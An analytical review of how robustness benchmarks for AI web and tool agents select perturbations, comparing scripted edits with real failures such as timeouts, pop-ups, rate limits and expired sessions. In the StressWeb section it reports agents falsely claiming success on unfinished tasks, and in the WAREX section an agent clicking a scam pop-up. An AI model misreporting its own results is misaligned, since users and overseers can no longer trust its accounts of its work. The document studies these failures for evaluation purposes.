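On runs of five calls, an agent that cannot recover from faults would therefore keep 90% of its clean accuracy. A high ratio of accuracy under faults to clean accuracy is hard to interpret without knowing how many faults the agent encountered.

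This analysis relies on the pseudocode, and the released harness may behave differently. It also does not show why the fault scores are so high. The models may recover well from the errors they do see, and the environment scores are nearly as high even though no such wrapper protects the agent from the edits. The effect also depends on the number of calls in each run. A log of the faults that reached the agent would help settle this, particularly if the testers also reported accuracy for the affected runs alone.

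Hidden retries can be realistic. Deployed software often repeats a failed request before reporting an error, and a test of the whole system should include that behaviour. But a reader told only that the fault rate was 20% will probably assume the agent had to handle an error on one call in five.

### Indirect evidence from benchmark tasks

A single study cannot show how often test designs are based on convenience. Bean and colleagues reviewed 445 benchmark papers for construct validity, the degree to which a test measures what it is supposed to measure. They started with 46,114 papers from six leading conferences in machine learning and language processing, narrowed the set by keyword, and screened it with a language model. Then 29 experts selected and coded the final 445.

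The shares given earlier for convenience sampling, 12.3% of benchmarks entirely and another 27.0% in part, add up to 39.3%. But a later passage of the review gives 27.0% as the share of benchmarks that used convenience sampling, so the total is uncertain. The coding also involved judgement. On 46 papers that two people reviewed, agreement was only moderate (0.52, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance).

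Other figures in the review suggest that designers often start from what is available. About 43% of benchmarks reused data from existing ones, and fewer than 10% used complete real-world tasks. But 55.2% relied at least in part on targeted sampling, in which designers define the range of tasks they want and deliberately select from it.

These figures all concern task items, so they are only indirect evidence about perturbations. A designer can take tasks from the most convenient dataset and still choose the perturbations carefully. The evidence is more direct when a perturbation test reuses a whole benchmark, because any skew in the benchmark's tasks carries over to the test.

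The review's advice is compatible with scripted edits. Bean and colleagues ask designers to state the scope of what they measure and acknowledge what they exclude, as Rabanser and colleagues do for their environment edits. Bean and colleagues also recommend including variations that probe known weaknesses of language models, such as sensitivity to small changes in a prompt. A script or a language model can easily produce many of these variations.

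### From the test mix to real use

Measuring how much a skewed selection of perturbations distorts a score requires the agent's operational profile, a list of conditions whose frequencies add up to 1. The classical definition of reliability as the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions also assumes such a profile.

For each condition, let q be its share of the test, p its share of real use, and r the agent's retention ratio under it. Then, summing over all conditions:

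test score = Σ q × r

field score = Σ p × r

bias = test score − field score = Σ (q − p) × r

The field score is the share of its clean accuracy that the agent would keep in real use, provided that the tasks themselves are comparable. Here is an example with invented figures:

| Condition | Retention ratio (r) | Share of test (q) | Share of real use (p) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted edits | 0.98 | 0.90 | 0.40 |
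| Field conditions | 0.70 | 0.10 | 0.60 |

test score = 0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.70 = 0.952

field score = 0.40 × 0.98 + 0.60 × 0.70 = 0.812

If this agent solves 80% of tasks without perturbation, you would expect from the test that it will solve about 76% in real use, but it will solve only about 65%. Both mixes include only perturbed runs, and adding some unperturbed runs would narrow the gap.

With two groups of conditions, the bias is a product of two differences:

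bias = (0.90 − 0.40) × (0.98 − 0.70) = 0.50 × 0.28 = 0.14

The bias disappears if either difference is zero. If the test used the same 40/60 mix as real use, both scores would be 0.812. If the agent kept 0.90 of its accuracy under both kinds of perturbation, both scores would be 0.90 whatever the mix. With more than two groups, equal ratios still make the bias zero, because p and q each add up to 1 and r × (1 − 1) = 0.

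A test full of scripted edits can also understate an agent's robustness, if the agent copes worse with those edits than with field conditions. A large share of easily generated perturbations therefore doesn't prove that a score is too high.

Published averages already involve an implicit choice of q. Rabanser and colleagues weight faults, environment edits and rephrased prompts equally in their robustness score, and Zheng and colleagues do the same with the four families of ToolRobustBench. With the averages from the dashboard, equal weights give a score of 0.93, while a deployment with 80% rephrased prompts and 10% each of the other two perturbations would score 0.88. Rabanser and colleagues also publish the three ratios separately, so readers can apply their own weights.

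Reweighting is impossible for a condition that the test omits. Suppose the test in the invented example contained scripted edits alone. It would report 0.98, and the retention ratio for the other 60% of real use could be anything from 0 to 1. The field score would then lie somewhere between these limits:

lowest = 0.40 × 0.98 + 0.60 × 0 = 0.392

highest = 0.40 × 0.98 + 0.60 × 1 = 0.992

Even a few tests of the missing condition would narrow this range greatly, so a designer on a small budget may gain more from covering another condition than from adding a thousand tests with renamed fields.

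The formula also assumes that the test measures the right r, but a test that uses a stand-in may not, even when its mix is perfect. Suppose the test uses the same 40/60 mix as real use but represents field conditions by single error messages. If the agent keeps 0.95 of its accuracy under those messages but would keep 0.70 under the real conditions, the test score is 0.40 × 0.98 + 0.60 × 0.95 = 0.962, while the field score is 0.812, an error of 0.15 due entirely to the stand-in.

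The hardest quantity to obtain is p. Rabanser and colleagues regard an agent's operational profile as open-ended, since the agent may encounter websites, tools and instructions that nobody listed when designing it. They offer their metrics as a working substitute until the field can define such profiles. A company that runs one agent with a fixed set of tools has an easier task, because it can count slow responses, refused calls and expired sessions in its own logs. It has to include the runs where the agent coped, because counting only failures would leave out the conditions the agent handles well.

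## The case for choosing perturbations from records of real failures

A company can use its logs to choose which perturbations to build, as well as to weight the results. Under this approach, a designer lists and ranks the failures that occur in use, and only then checks which ones a script can produce. Any that are too hard to produce stay on the list as known gaps.

### The rule from chaos engineering

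The idea comes from chaos engineering, which Netflix pioneered. Engineers deliberately cause failures in a running system to find its weaknesses before customers do. *Let it be Chaos in the Plumbing!* (2025), a review of 50 practitioner sources, found that the core tenets of chaos engineering remain influential.

*Principles of Chaos Engineering*, the movement's own statement, describes a four-step experiment. Engineers pick a measurable output that indicates normal behaviour, predict that it will hold steady, introduce events such as crashed servers or severed connections, and compare the affected group with a control group. The rule is to prioritise events "either by potential impact or estimated frequency", and ease of generation is not a criterion. Events can also include non-failures, such as a spike in traffic.

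Impact and frequency can produce different rankings, as in this example with invented figures:

| Condition | Runs affected | Affected runs that fail because of it | All runs lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Renamed field | 20% | 1% | 0.2% |
| Rate limit | 10% | 20% | 2.0% |
| Expired login | 2% | 60% | 1.2% |

Renamed fields are the most frequent failure and expired logins have the greatest impact, but the rate limit causes the most failed runs. A designer who knows each failure's frequency and impact should multiply them and give extra weight to failures that do lasting damage, such as a double booking.

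Choosing perturbations by frequency alone can also mislead. *Terminal Agents Suffice for Enterprise Automation* (2026) examined agents whose tool calls were almost all requests to ServiceNow, a business software platform. Successful and failed tasks had similar rates of API errors, so the agents generally recovered from them. A designer who copied the most common error from those logs would have tested something the agents already handled.

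Cloud providers now recommend the same approach for agents. AWS's *AGENTREL06-BP03 Regularly test degraded system performance* advises teams to build experiments for the "failure modes most likely to affect agent reliability" and to run them at least monthly. It also advises them to write down beforehand which fallback they expect, how much degradation they accept and how long recovery may take. AWS sells the fault-injection service that this guidance recommends.

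### AgentRobustBench

In May 2026, Zhou and colleagues tried to base a whole benchmark on real failures. Each of its 22 perturbation types is based on a GitHub bug report or a published study. They applied these types to 199 seed tasks, which produced 3,522 altered test cases, and ran 21 models on them.

They sort the types by which part of the agent's situation changes. The drops below are averages over the 21 models, calculated from the published results. Average accuracy on the unchanged tasks was 66%.

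| Category | What changes | Types | How the change is made | Average drop in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Observation | Typos or rephrasing in the request and the tool descriptions | 4 | Edit before the run | 3 |
| Action | An extra tool with the same name or a similar purpose | 6 | Edit before the run | 15 |
| Reward | Names and descriptions that suggest a tool is cheap or fast | 6 | Edit before the run | 41 |
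| Transition | An error in place of the first tool result | 6 | One message during the run | 29 |

No model lost as much as 5 points on the observation category. Larger models did not reliably do better on the reward and transition categories. But the open models had at most 32 billion parameters, and the only closed model was OpenAI's o4-mini, from 2025, so today's leading agents may perform differently across the categories.

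The 22 perturbation types consist of sixteen text edits and six single error messages, and none of them needs a running clock, stored state or a second actor. Starting from real failures therefore produced much the same kinds of perturbation as looking for convenient ones would have.

An appendix helps explain why. Zhou and colleagues list eight more failure modes that they found in bug reports and left out. They could add four of these by editing data, including tool results that contain hidden instructions. The other four need an environment that executes tools during the test:

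- a tool that returns stale data
- a call that fails because an earlier, necessary call was missing or had failed
- a call to a tool that doesn't exist
- a value of the wrong type.

This is more direct evidence of convenience bias than a count of perturbations could be. The designers had records of these failures and cited the missing infrastructure as a reason for postponing the tests.

### What the bug reports support

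The grounding in real failures also has weak points. Zhou and colleagues checked their sources and found that two of the bug reports did not describe the problems they were cited for. They found other evidence and kept both perturbations. That is reasonable when the new evidence is better, but it suggests that they had chosen at least some of the perturbation types before looking for matching failures.

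Even an accurate report may describe a different failure from the one the test simulates. The timeout perturbation is based on a report that LangChain, a framework for building agents, set no time limit on requests by default, so an agent could hang forever. In the benchmark, the agent immediately receives a message that the tool has timed out, which is the information it lacked in the real failure.

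Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that four perturbation types have no exactly matching bug report. Two of these abbreviate the correct tool's name, and they were the hardest in the reward category, with no model above 22%. In one example from the paper, a user asks for the capital of Brazil. The clean version has a tool called `country_info.capital`. The altered version adds `cou_info.cap` and makes it the only right answer, so a model that still calls the original tool scores zero.

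Zhou and colleagues call this "name bias", because the model didn't consult the description that distinguishes the new tool. But the user would presumably have got the right city either way. Excluding the two abbreviation types reduces the average drop in the reward category from 41 points to 31, about the same as for runtime errors, and reduces o4-mini's drop from 33 to 13. So the benchmark's largest effect depends heavily on two of the types with the weakest link to real failures.

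A designer also could not work out how often each failure occurs by counting bug reports. People file reports when software surprises them, and mostly for projects with a public tracker. They don't report a rate limit that the agent handled well or one that every developer already expects.

AgentRobustBench computes its overall score by averaging over all altered cases, which gives runtime errors 34% of the weight, action changes 24%, observation changes 23% and reward changes 20%. These shares depend on how many seed tasks could be altered in each way, so they don't measure how often agents encounter each type of change in practice.

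### When a retry is the wrong answer

After each of the six runtime errors, only a correct tool call on the next turn earns credit, but the results differ widely:

| Message after the first call | Average accuracy, 21 models | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| None (clean tasks) | 66% | 71% |
| Malformed response | 52% | 67% |
| Timeout | 51% | 62% |
| Server error | 43% | 61% |
| Response in an unexpected format | 36% | 52% |
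| Rate limit | 23% | 7% |
| Login error | 17% | 10% |

The two errors with the lowest scores are the ones for which an immediate retry makes the least sense. A service with a real quota would probably refuse the repeated call. If many agents retry at once, they can prolong the overload, and *Principles of Chaos Engineering* lists "retry storms" as a weakness. According to the login message, the credentials are invalid or expired, so repeating the call with them won't help, and some services lock an account after several failed attempts.

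An agent that stops and asks the user to log in again may be doing the right thing, but it scores zero. Some of the low scores probably reflect agents that gave up too easily, but the scoring does not distinguish those agents from sensibly cautious ones. Without these two errors, the average drop in the transition category is 21 points instead of 29.

A single timeout message can also make the test too easy. When Zhou and colleagues repeated the timeout on up to three calls, one small model's recovery rate fell from 47.7% to 14.6%. An outage that outlasts the first retry is therefore a much harder test than the default, although both are called timeouts.

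### AgentNoiseBench

Interaction logs are a better source than bug reports because they include ordinary runs as well as surprising ones. Wang, Chen and colleagues, a group that includes researchers at the Chinese delivery company Meituan, used such logs for *AgentNoiseBench*, a benchmark published in February 2026. They combined manual annotation with frequency counts from large-scale logs of users and agents, and kept types of "noise" that were both common and disruptive to the interaction.

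The result is five types of user noise and five of tool noise. Users give ambiguous or contradictory instructions, add irrelevant details, change the subject, or probe the limits of what the agent knows. Tools fail, return too much information, or return results that are incomplete, wrong or misleading.

The group added this noise to existing benchmarks and tested 24 models, with four runs per task. Accuracy fell by an average of 20.8% relative to the clean tasks. The table shows some of the scores on τ²-Bench, a set of simulated customer-service conversations, and retention ratios calculated from them.

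| Model | Clean | User noise | Tool noise | Retention, user noise | Retention, tool noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Max, with reasoning | 0.87 | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.90 | 0.64 |
| GPT-5.2, with reasoning | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.61 | 0.89 | 0.75 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, with reasoning | 0.73 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| o3 | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.57 | 0.97 | 0.81 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.89 | 0.54 |

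Tool noise did more damage than user noise for every model here. Wang and colleagues suggest that a model can often infer what a muddled request means, but has no other source for the facts that a broken tool should have supplied. Outright tool failures were the most harmful type. Noise in the middle of a task usually did more harm than noise at the start or end. AgentRobustBench always places its error at the first call, so it may not test agents when they are most vulnerable.

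The logs determined which types of noise entered the benchmark, but a separate procedure determined what the noise looks like. A language model writes it, following a prompt that the group tuned against a reference agent (o3 is their example):

best prompt = the prompt θ that maximises the reference agent's loss of performance on G(x; θ), provided that the task stays solvable

Here x is a user message or a tool result, and G(x; θ) is the version of x that the noise-writing model produces under prompt θ. The group then froze the prompt and used it for every agent, so all of them received noise from the same source.

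This tuning departs from the logged frequencies even within a single type. Suppose the logs show that 90% of incomplete responses lack a field that the agent doesn't need, and 10% lack one that it must look up elsewhere. Suppose also that the agent keeps 0.98 of its accuracy in the first case and 0.50 in the second. At the logged frequencies, the retention ratio is:

0.90 × 0.98 + 0.10 × 0.50 = 0.932

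A prompt tuned to do damage will tend to produce the second case. If it produces only that case, the ratio is 0.50. That figure is useful to a developer looking for weaknesses, but it poorly predicts how the agent will perform in use.

The solvability condition changes the mix in the other direction because it removes cases that nobody could complete. For example, a real service may be down all afternoon, and then the agent's best move is to report the problem.

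Wang and colleagues expected that noise capable of disrupting a strong agent would also disrupt others, and the scores are consistent with this. Under tool noise, o3 kept a larger share of its τ²-Bench accuracy than any other model. If o3 was the reference model for tuning the noise in the published runs, the tuning did not make the noise disrupt o3 more than the others.

None of the ten types is specifically a slow page, an expired login, a shared quota or a change made by another person. Some of these may be counted among the outright tool failures. Others may be missing because choosing from records can only find recorded conditions, and message logs often don't show how long the agent waited or what else was happening in the system.

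### How often the six field conditions occur

Published figures cover some of the conditions, and most of them measure something slightly different from what a test designer needs.

*WAREX* calls connection problems such as slow loading and timeouts common, citing a 2006 measurement study. *RECEIPT* (2026) analysed three months of work by six developers and their coding agents, and found a timeout marker in 108 of 91,469 tool calls. That is 0.12% of calls, or about one timeout per session. The Princeton fault test described earlier would produce timeouts roughly five times as often.

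Two annotators checked the marked calls and agreed that 27 of the 81 timeouts came from loops the agent itself had written to wait for unfinished work, such as a software build. A designer who attributed all 81 to slow services would overestimate that problem by half. These agents worked mainly through a command line, so the rate for web pages could be quite different.

The largest figures on rate limits come from a vendor report, Datadog's *State of AI Engineering*, which draws on monitoring data from more than a thousand customers. In February 2026, 5% of calls to language models failed, and rate limits caused 60% of those failures, or 3% of all calls. In March, 2% failed, and rate limits caused almost a third of those failures, or about 0.65% of all calls.

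For a run with 20 model calls, and assuming that the errors are independent, the chance of at least one rate limit would be:

February: 1 − (1 − 0.03)²⁰ ≈ 0.46

March: 1 − (1 − 0.0065)²⁰ ≈ 0.12

Rate limits tend to arrive in bursts, so the real share of affected runs is probably lower. The figures are also for calls to the model's provider, whereas the simulated failures in agent tests usually imitate a refusal by a tool. Datadog identifies rate limits by the code 429, but *SilentProbe* (2026), a study of services that agents use as tools, found one vendor that signals them with code 400, which normally means a faulty request. Any count based on 429 would miss these.

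**Logins and blocked access.** Tests on live websites provide some rates for these failures, though mostly as a by-product. In *Back to Basics* (2026), nine sites blocked the researchers' network, which affected 20 of the 300 tasks (6.7%) in the benchmark Online-Mind2Web. On WebVoyager, another live benchmark, a single site accounted for 43 of 643 tasks (also 6.7%). The share was higher in *WebFovea* (2026), where 16 of 100 tasks were on sites that the researchers' network couldn't reach.

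These rates depend on the list of sites and the network, and may also depend on how the agent controls its browser. *Beyond the Landing Page* (2026) compared two crawler set-ups on 875 pages on the same day. When Playwright, a common automation tool, launched the browser, the rate of fingerprinting under a strict definition rose from 21.0% to 46.4%. Fingerprinting identifies a browser by its technical traits, and sites can use it to detect bots. A log of human visits to the same pages would therefore be a poor guide to what an agent encounters.

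*Emergence WebVoyager* (2026) names Amazon and Cambridge Dictionary among the sites that intermittently show CAPTCHAs or deny access. Several of the earlier studies it compares counted a CAPTCHA or rate limit as a failure by the agent, while *Back to Basics* left blocked tasks out. Leaving them out makes sense for comparing agents' skill, but the score then omits a condition that agents face in real use. *Emergence WebVoyager* also argues that agents should not be expected to bypass CAPTCHAs, so a good test would need to reward handing over to a person.

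A second vendor source, *Web Bench* from the browser-agent company Skyvern, covers 5,750 tasks on 452 popular websites. Skyvern lists blocked access, CAPTCHAs and logins as the three largest kinds of infrastructure failure, but gives no percentages in its account. None of these sources measures how often a login expires halfway through a task.

**Pop-ups.** Skyvern also reports agents that couldn't close a subscription notice or other dialog, again without a rate. *BrowserArena* (2025) shows how a designer can choose perturbations without one. It collected people's comments on individual steps of agents' runs, grouped them, and found three prominent problems: CAPTCHAs, pop-up banners and going directly to a web address. It then wrote new tasks likely to reproduce each problem and ran several models on them. This order follows the rule from chaos engineering, although the new tasks measure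 only how agents react to a pop-up, not how often they meet one.

The evidence is thinnest for concurrency. Datadog names shared quotas and bursts of simultaneous requests as causes of rate-limit errors, but doesn't say how many errors they cause. None of these sources reports how often another person changes the data an agent is working on.

**Drifting state.** In *WebFovea*, the stored answer no longer matched the live site in 13 of 100 tasks, because the data had changed or the site defined a measure differently. This shows how quickly facts on the web can go out of date, but it is weaker evidence about an agent's own saved preferences and files, which may age at a different rate.

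A designer can therefore find a rough rate for several of the six conditions in some population of agents, but even the order of magnitude is uncertain for concurrency, expired logins and an agent's ageing memory.

### If the frequencies keep changing

Defenders of scripted edits can reply that real failures have no fixed frequencies to copy. An agent's operational profile is open-ended, as Rabanser and colleagues point out, and it shifts. In Datadog's figures, the rate of rate-limit errors fell by more than three quarters in a month, so a test that reproduced February's mix would have been out of date in March.

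The spread of agents may itself change the profile. Emergence WebVoyager predicts that websites will restrict automated visitors more as agents become common, and *TimeWarp* (2026), which tests agents on past versions of websites, also predicts tighter anti-bot measures. TimeWarp notes that websites take a long time to change meaningfully, so measuring the changes directly would require repeating the same experiment over months or years.

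These are good reasons to distrust a precise profile, but choosing a perturbation requires much less precision than forecasting a score. Suppose that a rate limit affects between 12% and 46% of runs, as in the calculation above, and that nothing else goes wrong. If a test has shown that the agent keeps 0.70 of its accuracy in affected runs, its overall retention lies between these values:

at 46%: 0.54 × 1 + 0.46 × 0.70 = 0.862

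at 12%: 0.88 × 1 + 0.12 × 0.70 = 0.964

If nobody has tested the agent under a rate limit, its retention in affected runs could be anywhere from 0 to 1, so its overall retention could be anywhere from 0.54 to 1. That 46-point range is much wider than the range of about 10 points that comes from uncertainty about how often rate limits occur. A designer who knows only that a condition is fairly common therefore has enough reason to include it in the tests.

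*Principles of Chaos Engineering* also says that usage can change at any time, and for that reason recommends sampling real traffic and running experiments continuously. A company can do the same for its own agent by counting how often each condition occurs every month and adjusting their weights in the tests, without rebuilding the tests. This is harder for a public benchmark, which serves many deployments and must stay the same long enough to compare models.

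The reply is a stronger argument against relying on records alone. Logs cover only past agents and services, so a company whose agent has only answered questions has no record of what will happen once the agent can issue refunds. Logs may also contain few examples of rare, very expensive failures. In such cases, potential impact, the other half of the rule, has to guide the choice, and estimating it without records requires judgement about what could go wrong.

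## Whether slow pages, pop-ups and logins can be simulated faithfully

Agents encounter slow pages, pop-ups and logins mainly in web browsers. Testers can already produce slow pages and pop-ups with little effort, often without changing the agent or the benchmark. Logins are harder because they depend on things outside the page, such as a password, a phone or the site's rules about automated visitors.

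### What a slow page does to an agent

A web page usually loads in parts. The text may appear first, followed by images, advertisements and the scripts that make the buttons work. A person who sees a half-finished page waits a moment, but an agent captures the page and spends several seconds choosing an action, and the page may have changed by the time it acts.

In *Atomicity for Agents*, Jiang, Liu and colleagues (2026) built test pages that change on a fixed schedule between the moment an agent captures the page and the moment it acts. In one of them, the user wants to buy item A, but an advertisement loads after the capture and pushes A aside, so a click on A's old position opens the advertisement. All ten open-source agents in the study failed on at least one type of change. Agents that click on screen coordinates were the most vulnerable to moving elements, while agents that refer to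 an element by its identifier often still reached the right one.

A faithful simulation of a slow page has to keep loading the page while the model generates its next action. Parts of the page have to appear at different times, and loading has to finish eventually, so that waiting is a sensible response. Tests usually substitute a timeout message, which loses most of this, including the need to infer that a missing button is still loading.

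### The WAREX proxy

*WAREX* comes closer by placing a proxy, a program that relays web traffic, between the browser and the site. Its predecessor *WABER* introduced the approach and tried it with two agents on WebArena. The proxy works in four steps:

1. The browser sends its request to the proxy. Web traffic is encrypted, so the proxy keeps one encrypted connection to the browser and another to the site, and the tester installs a certificate that makes the browser trust it.
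2. The proxy compares the request with the tester's rules. A rule can name an address or a pattern of addresses, and can apply to the third request, to every third request or to a random few.
3. If a rule matches, the proxy delays the response, replaces it with an error or rewrites the page. Otherwise it passes the response on.
4. The browser displays the result, and the agent chooses its next action.

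The site, the benchmark and the agent keep their original code. Cookies and other browser data are kept through a fault, so the agent can carry on afterwards. With no faults switched on, the proxy didn't change success rates and added about 10% to the running time.

The main experiments used GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on three benchmarks. WebArena hosts its own sites, REAL uses replicas of sites such as Amazon and Uber, and WebVoyager uses popular live sites. To simulate a network error, the proxy waited ten seconds and then returned an error page. The testers repeated the runs with a short instruction telling the agent to refresh the page after a transient error.

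| Benchmark | Tasks | Success, no fault | Success, network error | Success, with instruction | Steps per task, in the same order |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebArena | 660 | 12.4% | 3.7% | 7.1% | 12.6, 3.2, 6.4 |
| REAL | 112 | 17.0% | 4.5% | 3.6% | 18.6, 6.3, 19.0 |
| WebVoyager | 643 | 42% | 2% | 41% | 17.1, 24.4, 18.0 |

On WebVoyager, the instruction raised the retention ratio from 0.05 to 0.98. The model could evidently recover from this fault, but its default behaviour prevented it, probably because the harness sends the agent to Google when it meets an error. The new instruction is to refresh the page instead. A developer who saw only the 2% might start looking for a better model when a few sentences of instruction would fix the problem.

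REAL did not recover. With the instruction, the agent took three times as many steps and no longer gave up early, but it solved four tasks instead of five. The reason is unclear. Given the same instruction, another model, Qwen2.5-VL, reloaded pages 90 times under server errors but only twice under network errors, so some models may not treat the advice to refresh as covering network errors.

The WebVoyager figures warrant some caution because the paper contradicts itself about server errors. The text reports a 0.25% gain from the instruction, but the appendix shows a rise from 30% to 41%. The instruction also helps only if a reload clears the fault, which it would not do during a longer outage.

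The network error only partly simulates a slow page, because the agent waits ten seconds and then receives an error page instead of the late content. Another WAREX fault is closer to a slow page. It delays only the scripts, by ten seconds, so the page appears with broken buttons or missing images. On WebVoyager, delaying five requests per task did no harm, probably because live pages load so many scripts that a few late ones rarely matter. The delays did more harm on WebArena and REAL, whose sites have fewer scripts.

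### How slow is slow?

In *WAREX*, the delay an agent could tolerate varied with the program controlling its browser. Agents using Playwright got notably worse once scripts arrived more than five seconds late, while the agent using Selenium, a similar program, coped with delays of up to 30 seconds.

The paper does not explain the difference, but the harness's waiting rule probably does. After each action, the harness has to decide when to capture the page again. Suppose a button appears after eight seconds:

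| Waiting rule | What the agent gets |
|---|---|
| Capture after 3 seconds | A page without the button |
| Wait for the whole page, for at most 5 seconds | An unfinished page or an error |
| Wait for the whole page, for at most 30 seconds | The finished page |

With the last rule, the agent never sees a slow page, and the run just takes longer. *WEBSERV* (2025), a system for training web agents, applies a stricter version, waiting until the page has made no network requests for a set period, such as half a second, and reporting an explicit error if that never happens. This is good engineering, but a tester who injects an eight-second delay into such a harness will learn almost nothing about how the agent handles slow pages.

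The two browser programs also ran different agents on different sites, so the WAREX thresholds don't isolate the effect of either program. A delay in a published test is hard to interpret unless the testers state how long the harness waits.

### Newer models

The WAREX agents were weak even without faults, and current agents are much stronger. *RealGUINoise* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a more recent comparison, applying 42 kinds of interface "noise" to 172 web tasks and 35 phone tasks. Six of its seven agents ran on GPT-5.5 and the seventh on Claude Opus 4.8. An agent passed a task if at least one of its three attempts succeeded.

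Every agent's score fell, with relative losses ranging from 13.8% to 78.6%. The best agent's score dropped from 85.6% to 71.4%. Changes to timing caused the largest average relative loss, at 35.3%, and changes to appearance caused the smallest, at 16.0%.

This supports the idea that changes in timing are harder for agents than changes in appearance, but the 35.3% figure covers more than slow pages. The timing category also includes incoming calls and notifications on the phone tasks, which caused some of the largest losses. The limit of ten steps per run also left agents little room to recover.

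Agents can apparently learn to recover from injected faults. In the 2026 journal version of *WAREX*, training Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on examples of such recoveries raised its recovery rate by a relative 88.9%. Some of that gain may reflect familiarity with WAREX's own error pages.

### Pop-ups

Websites interrupt visitors with pop-ups such as consent notices, subscription offers and surveys. These may appear immediately or after a delay, cover part of the page, and stay closed on later visits if the site remembers the visitor's choice. A faithful simulation of a pop-up has to intercept clicks, include a way to close it, and let the task continue afterwards.

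Some early tests simulated pop-ups much more simply. They added one to the screenshot and page description that the agent received, and recorded whether the agent clicked on it. *WAREX* points out that such a test stops at the first click, so it can't show whether the agent recovers.

Real, clickable pop-ups are now easy to insert. A proxy can add one to a page before it reaches the browser. *SusBench* (2025), which tests agents on manipulative designs, uses a browser extension that checks each page after it loads and makes the planned change if the page matches the target.

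Whether a pop-up blocks an agent depends on how the agent perceives the page. *BrowserArena* ran 80 tasks on the BBC's website, which reliably showed a privacy banner. DeepSeek R1, the only one of the five models without screenshots, never noticed the banner but declared its tasks complete more often than any other model. *BrowserArena* concludes that R1 couldn't tell its task was unfinished. But R1 worked from a list of page elements, so it may have been able to read the article behind the banner. An independent check of the answers would have shown which explanation was right.

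### StressWeb

In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested pop-ups alongside several scripted changes, so the sizes of the effects can be compared. They wrote the tasks first, then had an AI system generate ten websites to support them, including a shop, a calendar, an email service and a file store. People checked and repaired the sites. Each of eight models attempted the 149 tasks in seven settings, for 1,043 runs per model, and computer science graduate students provided a human baseline.

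The score is the checkpoint pass rate, which is the share of milestones the agent reaches, such as opening the right page or completing a form. The averages below are calculated from the published results.

| Setting | What changes | GPT-5.2 | Average of 8 models | Steps taken by people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Nothing | 55.5 | 54 | 7.0 |
| Page code | Split text, hidden decoys, changed attributes | 49.6 | 50 | 7.0 |
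| Appearance | Text size, rotation and position | 49.1 | 46 | 7.0 |
| Failed actions | Clicks and text entries fail with probability 0.35 | 45.5 | 46 | 10.3 |
| Pop-ups | Windows with varying prompts and rules | 39.8 | 43 | 9.7 |
| Double click, announced | Some single clicks no longer work, and the page explains why | 29.0 | 31 | 7.8 |
| Double click, silent | The same, without an explanation | 23.4 | 26 | 7.7 |

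People passed every checkpoint in every setting. GPT-5.2 lost nearly 16 points with pop-ups and about 6 with altered page code, so here the condition found in real use was considerably harder for it than the scripted edit.

But the silent double click lowered scores twice as much as the pop-ups did, and a script can make that change too. Users know double clicks from desktop file managers, but few shops or booking sites require them. The most damaging change therefore need not be the most realistic. A designer who keeps whatever lowers scores most could end up with a benchmark of double clicks, which would be as unrepresentative as a benchmark of renamed fields.

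The failures still revealed two problems a developer would want to know about, even if the change that exposed them is rare. Agents often repeated an action that had done nothing, once 92 times in a row. Some then reported success anyway, and under the double-click changes agents claimed up to 5.3 times as many successes as they achieved.

Part of the loss may come from the 100-step limit. GPT-5.2 averaged 66 steps on the clean sites, 78 with pop-ups and 96 with silent double clicks, so some runs probably reached the limit before the agent had finished.

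### Why harmless pop-ups gave different results

StressWeb's result and *WAREX*'s remark that agents typically handled harmless pop-ups correctly seem to conflict, but both can be right because the pop-ups differed. *WAREX* gives no figures for its remark, which refers to simple windows with a visible close button. The windows in StressWeb varied in their wording and in what the agent had to do to continue. Calling an agent "robust to pop-ups" therefore means little without a description of the pop-ups.

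A pop-up's content matters too. WAREX showed agents a window offering free bitcoin, with a large green button that led to an unrelated site. GPT-4o clicked the button in 109 of 112 tasks. A test with only consent notices would not have revealed this behavior.

A completed task also doesn't show that the pop-up was harmless. Wu and colleagues compared the agent's actions with and without noise in cases where both runs succeeded. A very small close button changed the sequence of actions more than any other kind of noise. Such detours add time and expense, and they may also be risky on a site where clicking the wrong button has serious consequences.

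### Expired sessions

After a user logs in, the site keeps a record called a session and recognises the browser by a cookie. Sites usually limit how long a session can be inactive, how long it can last in total, or both. *LearnAdapt Praxis* (2026), which describes a workplace learning platform, gives limits of 30 minutes and four hours.

A single "401 unauthorized" message does not capture some login failures seen on the same platform. In an earlier release, a timeout could produce a new login form whose security token did not belong to any stored session, so the next login failed even with the right password. A similar failure occurred when a user signed out in one browser tab and tried to log in from an old form in another. An agent that concluded its password was wrong would have been mistaken, but a test built on a 401 message could not reveal this mistake.

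To simulate an expired login faithfully, the server must end the session, reject further requests until the agent logs in again, and then let it resume. The test designer must also decide what happens to a half-completed form.

Most of the web benchmarks whose treatment of logins is documented avoid the problem:

- *The Hard Part Comes After Search* (2026) tests agents on tasks that use Google accounts. It supplies a freshly logged-in session before each task, with instructions for logging in again if the session expires.
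- *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) studies whether agents grant access that nobody asked for. Its test server has no login and treats every request as coming from the user.
- *WebPageBench* (2026) keeps the login state in the browser's storage, so it can't express a scenario that spans two browser sessions.
- CAP, a benchmark of tasks that span several sites, leaves out websites with access barriers, according to Liu, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *AgentHeal*.
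- *Emergence WebVoyager* reports that WebVoyager's designers aimed to exclude sites that show CAPTCHAs.

High scores on these benchmarks are therefore no evidence about how agents handle logins.

*PrimBench*, presented in an online demonstration as WebStress, does expire sessions in the middle of a task. It has seven replica sites, including an email service, a shop and a patient portal, and combines 519 base tasks with 530 altered versions. In the session-expiry version, the server returns code 401 after a set number of requests and keeps doing so until the agent logs in again. Repeating the failed action, which earned full credit in AgentRobustBench, therefore doesn't work.

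Counting requests instead of minutes makes session expiry repeatable, but an agent that sits idle for an hour stays logged in. The demonstration describes the design and lists eight models but gives no scores, so it doesn't show how well agents handle an expired session.

### Barriers that don't go away

Liu and colleagues report the most recent results on logins, but combine them with results on other barriers. Their AgentHeal covers nine families of barriers, including login requirements, CAPTCHAs, paywalls, bot defences and dead links. The barrier blocks the first link the agent opens and stays in place for the whole run. The agent succeeds if it finds a legitimate copy elsewhere or, when none exists, if it correctly reports the obstacle or asks the user for help.

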